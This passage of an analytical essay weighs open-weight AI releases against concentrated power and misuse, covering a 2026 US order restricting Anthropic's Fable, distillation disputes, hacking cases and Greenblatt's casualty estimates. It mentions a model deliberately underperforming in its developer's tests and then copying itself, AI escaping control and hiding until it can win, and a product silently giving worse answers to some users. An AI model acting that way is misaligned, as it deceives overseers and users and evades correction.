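The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, a technique it had reviewed and considered minor. The technique exposed a few simple, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (post reproduced by the programmer Willison, 2026).

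Users had alternatives during those 18 days, many of them closed models. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Japan considered turning to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 within days of the order and advertised it as a model that nobody could withdraw. CAISI (2026) judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 was good enough for much ordinary work, but a power company that had been using Mythos to search for flaws could not get the same results from it.

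It is also hard to tell how many people switched because of the order. The four most-used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese that week, Gordon reported, and demand there had been growing for other reasons, mainly price. The order may have a larger effect on planning. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said that no government had previously told a developer to restrict a model by nationality, and he expected companies and governments to reconsider which suppliers they rely on. If Washington applied such an order to every leading American model, foreign users would have far fewer closed models to choose from, and open weights would matter much more.

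Before the US government took a model away from its users in June, Anthropic had refused to let the government use Claude as it wished. The US defence department blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a fight over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Axios. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* specifies that Anthropic had refused to allow domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

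Open weights make it harder for a government or a developer to deny others the use of AI. They help foreign users when the US government cuts off their access, but a strong enough open-weight model would also have made Anthropic's refusal in February largely symbolic. Whether open weights spread power or concentrate it depends on whether the developer or the government is the greater threat at the time.

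Neither dispute shows how an open-weight model would perform against a coup. Anthropic obeyed an order from an elected government, and the government withdrew it within three weeks. Nobody was using Fable to command troops or break into military systems, so resisting didn't require an equally good model. The June order tested only whether people could keep access to a model, which even an old open-weight model can guarantee.

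### Governments and the supply of open weights

Governments can't recall downloaded weights, but they can influence which models developers publish next. The United States has considered several ways to restrict Chinese models. According to Axios reporting quoted by Interconnects, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List in 2025, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House also considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches.

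K3 revived these ideas. Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distillation and of using servers with restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning about distillation (Hamamoto, *Anthropic Names Seven Chinese Labs for "Illicit Distillation"*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations a smear.

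By mid-October the US had still not put the open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of limits on government purchases, support for American open models and technical defences. Anthropic, for example, stopped letting customers edit conversation history, which had helped some of them extract Claude's reasoning. If distillation saves Chinese developers as much computing power as Epoch AI guesses, such defences could lengthen the lag without a ban.

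A ban would mostly affect law-abiding Americans. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that developers elsewhere would keep using the models, and attackers could too. Interconnects argues that a ban would leave American companies with closed models that refuse many security tasks, while foreign attackers used Chinese models to probe those companies' systems. That argument is weaker where closed developers give verified defenders a version that refuses less, as Anthropic does.

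China's government has more direct control, because most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. In July 2026, the week K3 appeared, Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI. But on 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts technology developers have already made public. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

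An official could still refuse a simplified licence. The draft has not stopped releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But people who rely on open weights to restrain American companies are relying partly on Beijing's permission. In the earlier worked example, a release four months behind the frontier has a gap of 6.7 points, and the check fails when the gap reaches 10 points. If new releases stopped while the frontier kept gaining 20 points a year, the check would fail two months later.

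### Recorded misuse

Fake sexual images, which Kapoor and colleagues studied, are still the best-documented harm from open-weight models, and making them does not require a model near the frontier. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* acknowledges this harm, though it treats many other fears as exaggerated.

Hackers have also used open-weight models in a few known cases. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had sent government offices a malicious program called LAMEHUG. The program used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for collecting information and documents from infected computers. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The model was eight months old and small for the time, and a competent programmer could have written the commands. The case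 is evidence that state hackers have used open weights, but it doesn't show that the model made them much more dangerous.

A second case was a false alarm. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b to generate its attack code, but the program was a prototype by researchers at New York University. Even specialists with a copy of malicious software may struggle to tell who made it and whether anyone has used it.

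Misuse of closed models leaves better evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The company had noticed suspicious activity on its own service, investigated and banned the accounts. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, no company sees the requests. LAMEHUG was easier to study because it sent its requests to a model on Hugging Face's servers, but the attackers could have avoided this by running the model themselves.

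Counting known cases can therefore be very misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones. If developers detect 40 of the attacks with closed models, but investigators identify the model in only 4 of those with open ones, closed models appear ten times as dangerous. If attacks with open models then double, the record grows by only four cases, which could easily be due to chance. AISI also warns that people can run copies of open models on private systems "beyond monitoring".

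Investigators may not know which model a hosted service uses. Hamamoto reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding some users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. In July, Moonshot had denied distilling American models. If the accusation is true, some of what people attribute to an open-weight model may have come from a closed one.

None of these hacking cases involved R1 or Kimi K3. Price cuts followed K3 within two weeks, while the evidence of greater danger comes mainly from tests, such as GLM-5.3's results on ExploitBench. The record gives some support to the idea that near-frontier releases restrain companies' prices, but it is too thin to show whether misuse rose with those releases or stayed flat. OpenAI announced its price cut the day it took effect, but victims can take months to discover a break-in, and by early December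 2026 the K3 weights had been public for little more than four months.

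## How people who weigh both risks judge them

Too little misuse has been documented to settle much, so people who weigh misuse against larger dangers rely on estimates and analogies. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, has published one of the few numerical estimates. He concluded that a certain kind of release would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average but would probably still do more good than harm.

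### Greenblatt's estimate

In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with only a basic scientific education to make biological weapons. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) considered what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could give this help.

Greenblatt starts from Covid, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks such releases would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An extra 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 requires an extra chance of about 0.33%, or an average pandemic more than three times as deadly as Covid. Greenblatt does not set out this last step, but he says that much of the risk lies in unlikely and very bad outcomes. For example,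 a well-publicized first attack might inspire imitators, as mass shootings have. The whole estimate also depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists exist, and the threefold difference is small compared with his uncertainty about that number.

One reader, Vasco Grilo, compared the figure with deaths from past epidemics. He calculated that the average share of the world's population killed by epidemics each year between 1900 and 2023 would equal 2.36 million deaths a year at today's population. Greenblatt's 100,000 would add about 4% to that. Grilo said he had little idea whether this was too high or too low.

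The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* offers a better check. It reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The extra 1.2 percentage points would amount to Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year if the average epidemic killed about 8 million people, and to 12,000 if it killed 1 million.

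OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025, although most of those surveyed had not expected this until after 2030. That makes the 1.5% harder to interpret, because experts who thought the ability was years away may have imagined an AI that was also much better at everything else.

Greenblatt's figure also depends on comparing open release with a world where closed models have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons. He notes that several leading closed models of the time had no such safeguards. If an attacker can get the same help from a poorly guarded closed model, an open release adds fewer deaths.

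### What Greenblatt thinks the releases would gain

Lower prices and convenience could not justify 100,000 deaths a year. Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the annual loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset this, open release would have to raise the world's output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same model closed, and he doubts that it would.

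Greenblatt's argument rests instead on a larger danger, that AI systems escape human control and take over. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30%, and he expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. He thinks open weights reduce this danger in two ways. Safety researchers outside the companies can fine-tune an open model however they like, study it without its trained refusals and examine its internal calculations. The public also becomes more aware of what AI can do, which he says helps against other risks too, such as a coup by people using AI.

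If AI is expected to kill 20% of 8.2 billion people, that is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. To make up for the 100,000 deaths from one year of open release, the resulting safety research and awareness would have to reduce that total by only about one part in 16,000.

Nobody could measure an effect this small, and it could just as easily be harmful. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which he thinks is probably bad. If that effect outweighed the benefits by one part in 16,000, open release would cause another 100,000 deaths instead of preventing that many. His conclusion therefore depends much more on which effect is stronger than on his estimate of deaths from bioweapons.

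He does not campaign for such releases, which he says would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he thinks people whose main worry is an AI takeover should not campaign against them either. He would also consider it a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to publish such a model on its own authority, and suggests that an informed citizens' assembly could legitimately decide whether to release one.

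The two benefits Greenblatt counts, research and public awareness, do not require an open-weight model to match the frontier. Researchers can learn how deception arises by studying last year's model, and such a model can also alarm the public. Only public awareness bears on concentrated power, so Greenblatt's estimate weighs misuse mainly against the danger of an AI takeover and gives no figure for the value of open weights in countering concentrated power.

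### The commenters' objections

One commenter thought Greenblatt had exaggerated the value to research. The commenter said safety researchers had barely used the full DeepSeek R1 and mostly worked with models of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. Developers could therefore publish only small models, which would provide most of the research benefit and take longer to become useful to bioterrorists. They could also remove biology from a small model's training data without losing many customers. Someone replied that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter model and would probably move to larger ones as the tools improved. But the best open-weight models have since grown to trillions of parameters, which few university laboratories can run, so the commenter's objection is probably stronger now than in 2025.

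Another commenter pointed out that terrorists could already do a great deal of damage cheaply without biological weapons, and hardly ever try. Greenblatt agreed that this greatly reduces the risk, but said his estimate requires only a few slightly competent attempts, and that it is hard to be confident there will be none. A third commenter thought 0.1% was too low.

The most worrying objection was that a dangerous model might deliberately perform badly in its developer's tests, so that the developer publishes it by mistake, and might then copy itself from computer to computer. Greenblatt expects large companies and governments to stop publishing before models become that dangerous, though he admits they could underestimate a model.

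### When Greenblatt would oppose open release

Greenblatt would turn against open weights once models can make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is also fairly sure that release would be harmful once models can greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons. His case for open weights would weaken sooner if companies gave outside safety researchers good access to closed models, because open weights would then add less, or if governments and companies handled AI competently, because there would then be less danger for open weights to reduce. A solution to the problem of controlling AI might instead make him favour publishing even very capable models.

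The best closed models may already have passed the first threshold. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, or 1.24 times if the overall speedup was only 1.3 times.

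METR measured improvement from every source, including extra computing power, whereas Greenblatt referred to progress in algorithms. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

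If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind in this skill too, developers could publish one that crosses Greenblatt's threshold in the first half of 2027. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), the blogger danielms argues that this would matter little. He thinks the urgent danger is AI that improves itself inside the leading companies, and that other groups lack the computing power to make a published model improve itself. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models. His argument is sound for hobbyists and universities but weaker for the Chinese developers that publish the best open-weight models, because they have enough chips to trail the frontier by only a few months.

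### The case for openness at the frontier

The benefits Greenblatt describes would survive a rule that kept open models somewhat behind the frontier, but other writers object to such a rule. In August 2025, AI Frontiers published a commentary against what it called an unspoken consensus among developers for "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". OpenAI had just released gpt-oss, partly on the grounds that it was weaker than closed models such as GPT-5, which followed two days later. Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might not release future ones.

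The practice has continued. In October 2026, Meta launched its closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later it published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*).

The commentary argues that restrictions need evidence, and that a regulator should consider how likely and how serious a harm would be, and how certain those estimates are. In 2025 experts still disagreed about whether AI favoured attackers in hacking and whether it gave real help to people making biological weapons. Besides developers, banks can help prevent harm by blocking criminals' payments, and DNA suppliers can do so by refusing suspicious orders. Keeping open models less capable than closed ones would leave every business and public agency renting its most capable AI from a few companies, which the commentary compares to feudalism.

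This case is weaker by its own standard now than when it appeared. The commentary claimed that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages, but GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox have since shown that the advantage in hacking is not negligible. The evidence on biology is still disputed.

Its evidence of demand is also less helpful than it looks, because it shows that models behind the frontier are useful too. By August 2025 developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's and 160,000 of Alibaba's. People clearly want models they can adapt, but open-weight models had trailed the frontier for most of the time up to then.

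The commentary allows for some regulation, such as a rule requiring frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the results with government institutes and explain their decision.

Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026 had 235 corporate signatories by early August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). It argues that closed models are not automatically safe, because attackers can break into them, customers can misuse them and they can fail in ways outsiders would not notice. If a whole economy depends on a handful of them, each one is a single point of failure. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, notes that Anthropic did not sign, although it had made the same case in June, when the US government cut off Fable 5.

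An old open-weight model can guard against a single point of failure, and so can several closed suppliers in different countries. The letter's other argument, that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', does require a small gap. But it assumes that defenders will benefit more than attackers when both get the same model at the same time. Microsoft supports this assumption mainly by comparing open weights with open-source software, where many people can find a fault and share the repair. The comparison works for faults that defenders find in ordinary programs, but less well for faults in the model itself, because nobody can make people who have downloaded the model switch to a corrected version.

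The letter asks governments to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms". So its signatories should change their minds about a particular kind of model if attackers demonstrably gained more from it than defenders did.

### A research commons

Andy Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for a shared research centre where scientists from many institutions could work on frontier systems without joining a private laboratory. He thinks both sides of the debate ask for the wrong thing, and says the remedy for concentrated power is not "openness at all costs".

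Konwinski gives an example of the power he objects to. In June 2026 critics attacked an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski says the real problem was that the company thought the decision was its to make. The programmer antirez makes a similar complaint. He thinks AI could cause human extinction, but that the danger comes from a few chief executives whom nobody chose to make decisions for humanity, rather than from open models.

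Konwinski's precedent is the internet, which began as a research network. Telecommunications and computing companies had reasons to close it, but it stayed open because individuals such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it. The comparison's weakness is that publishing a web page was cheap, while Konwinski himself says that developing a new frontier model costs billions of dollars.

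He admits that the commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. That could produce good science, but a commons with much less computing power would probably build models that lag behind, and those would do little to restrain a company with a much better one. The commons would be a stronger check if the leading companies had to give it access to their best models. It would also have to decide whether to publish what it built, so it would only postpone the question of open weights.

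### Amodei and the secret model

Amodei answered the industry letter three days later in a statement from Anthropic. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. His second is misuse of AI for cyber or biological attacks, along with faults in the AI's own aims. He thinks open release is irrelevant to the first fear, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

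He is right that publishing other models would not stop a state from doing this. But open release matters more for governments that cannot train a frontier model themselves, because it could give them one that is close to the frontier. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people worry too much about terrorists and too little about a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions.

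Open weights may also help people resist an authoritarian government, because someone who runs a model on a private laptop does not have to send questions to a company that the police can pressure. An old model may be enough for that. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, calls open weights the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, which is too strong, since activists have other tools.

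Amodei wants three measures: stricter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two would also affect open weights, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If these two worked, those models would fall further behind and be less of a check on American companies, including Anthropic. The two fears in his statement do not include an American company seizing power, which is one of the main dangers in Forethought's report on coups.

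A testing rule would apply equally to open and closed models but might affect them very differently. If tests showed that an open and a closed model could both help an amateur make a virus, the closed developer could add filters, monitor its customers and release the model. The open developer would have to remove the ability or keep the weights private. The rule could therefore stop most near-frontier open releases without banning any category of model. That would depend on how well developers can remove dangerous abilities with methods such as data filtering.

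Amodei says that tests should decide whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, so evidence that they can should change his view. He also says that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons endanger it too. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds a similar view. He told Canadian legislators, according to the record at openparliament.ca, that endless open release could make the world unstable, but that developers should publish every model that does not carry such risks.

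### Waiting for the first harm

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said in August 2026 that he was neutral about open weights. He does not expect them to last but sees no need to fight them now. The best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for years. If the leading companies learn to control their AI, he argues, they will have those six months to warn everyone about what open models will soon become and to prepare. That depends on the companies noticing the danger and telling others.

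He relies on governments to limit misuse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after Covid, governments that had done little to prepare reacted very strongly, and he expects the same with AI. He thinks criminals will use open-weight models for hacking and cause billions of dollars in damage, and that governments will ban the models long before the internet collapses.

He thinks a similar sequence is likely in biology. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax letter that would have killed one person will then kill two, and governments will panic and act.

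Alexander raises the main objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack between the first stage and the second. In an invented example where effectiveness doubles every two months, going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or 18 months. If attempts come at random, once every two years on average, the chance of no warning attack in those 18 months is e^(−0.75), or 47%. If AI also raises the rate to two a year, the chance falls to e^(−3), or 5%.

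Alexander replies that AI probably will make attacks more frequent, and that hacking alone should alarm governments enough to act. The second claim is less convincing, because a wave of hacking might lead to better cyber defences without improving defences against biological attacks.

Another weakness of a late ban is that it can stop the next release but cannot recall the weights that made the first attack possible, which people can keep improving with fine-tuning. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if the models already in circulation cannot do catastrophic harm when the first warning comes. Alexander applies a similar test to AI takeover and concludes that waiting for a warning would be foolish, because a hostile AI would try to hide until it was ready to win.

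He also gives weight to what people would lose under a ban. Open weights are the only AI a user can truly own, and he says they might make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and living as serfs of a few companies. He adds that there are other ways to keep that freedom, but they are fewer and harder.

### Who profits

Almost everyone in this argument has a commercial interest in it. Artzi says that self-interest on all sides has taken over the discussion and kept it shallow. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a public dispute between Amodei, whose company sells access to closed models, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that both open and closed models need.

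Companies can profit from giving models away. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes this as the familiar strategy of making one product cheap to sell more of another. Start-ups that build on open-weight models also benefit. Harry Godfrey, whose trade association represents nearly 200 of them, said a ban on such models would be an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

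The same applies to warnings about concentration. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that American businesses use through APIs. Its author works for Reflection, which signed the industry letter.

Anthropic would gain from rules that restricted open models, because cheap open-weight models limit what it can charge. Amodei denies that this is his aim and points out that he opposes a ban, even though a ban would protect American companies from competition. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, since OpenAI also earns its money from closed models.

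This is a reason to give less weight to untested predictions that suit the person making them, though it doesn't show that anyone is wrong. Examples are the letter's confident claim that openness helps defenders and Amodei's suspicion that it will help attackers. Elizabeth Seger's opinion deserves more weight than most because it goes against her earlier emphasis. Her 2023 paper favored other ways of distributing power, but *Media Monitor* reports that she now calls preventing the mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

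### Which premise each position denies

The claim is that open-weight models limit concentrated power only when they are near the frontier, that misuse risk is also greatest there, and that the benefit and the danger therefore rise and fall together.

| Position | What it denies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | First and third premises | Research and public awareness do not require matching the frontier, while the danger begins at fixed abilities |
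| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | First premise | People can own and control a model that trails |
| Amodei, for Anthropic | First premise, and the second in part | No release restrains a secret state model, and tests should decide which models are dangerous |
| AI Frontiers | Second premise | The evidence of serious added risk is too weak |
| Microsoft's open letter | Second premise | Defenders benefit from the same models |
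| Konwinski | The conclusion | A commons could spread power without publishing everything |

Greenblatt and Alexander reject the first premise because they think a trailing model can still be valuable. Amodei rejects it because he thinks even a model that matched the frontier would not stop the government he fears most. If he is right, near-frontier releases carry the danger but provide no check on that government.

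Greenblatt and Alexander also consider a wider benefit than the one in the premise. Learning to control AI and owning a private assistant are both valuable, but neither would stop a group that had a much better model and wanted to take over a country.
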